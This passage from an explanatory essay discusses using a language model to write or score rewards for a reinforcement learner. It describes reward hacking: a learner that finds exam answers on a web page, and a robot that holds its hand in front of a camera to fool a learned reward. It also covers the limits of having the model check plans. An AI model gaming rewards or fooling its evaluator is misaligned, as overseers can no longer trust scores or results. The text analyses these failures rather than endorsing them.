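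The learner still receives only a number. The code that computes it can use only what the sensors measure, and no sensor measures whether Tom understood his mother-in-law's joke. If the exam moves online and the web page happens to contain the answers, a learner that finds them will be rewarded for a high score unless the code already covers that case. The language model would recognise this as cheating if someone asked it, but the learner has no way to ask and no reason to. The language model therefore gives the learner a better proxy for the aim, but if any machine has the aim itself, it is the language model.

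Engineers could have the language model score the learner's behaviour as it happens, instead of having it write the reward code in advance. It could then give the web page a low score. But its scores would be another learned reward, and a strong learner could find behaviour that it wrongly scores highly, as the robot did when it held its hand in front of the camera. The language model could also check the learner's plans before the learner acts on them. This would catch more of these tricks, but the model would have to understand the plans, and Silver and Sutton expect that agents which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.
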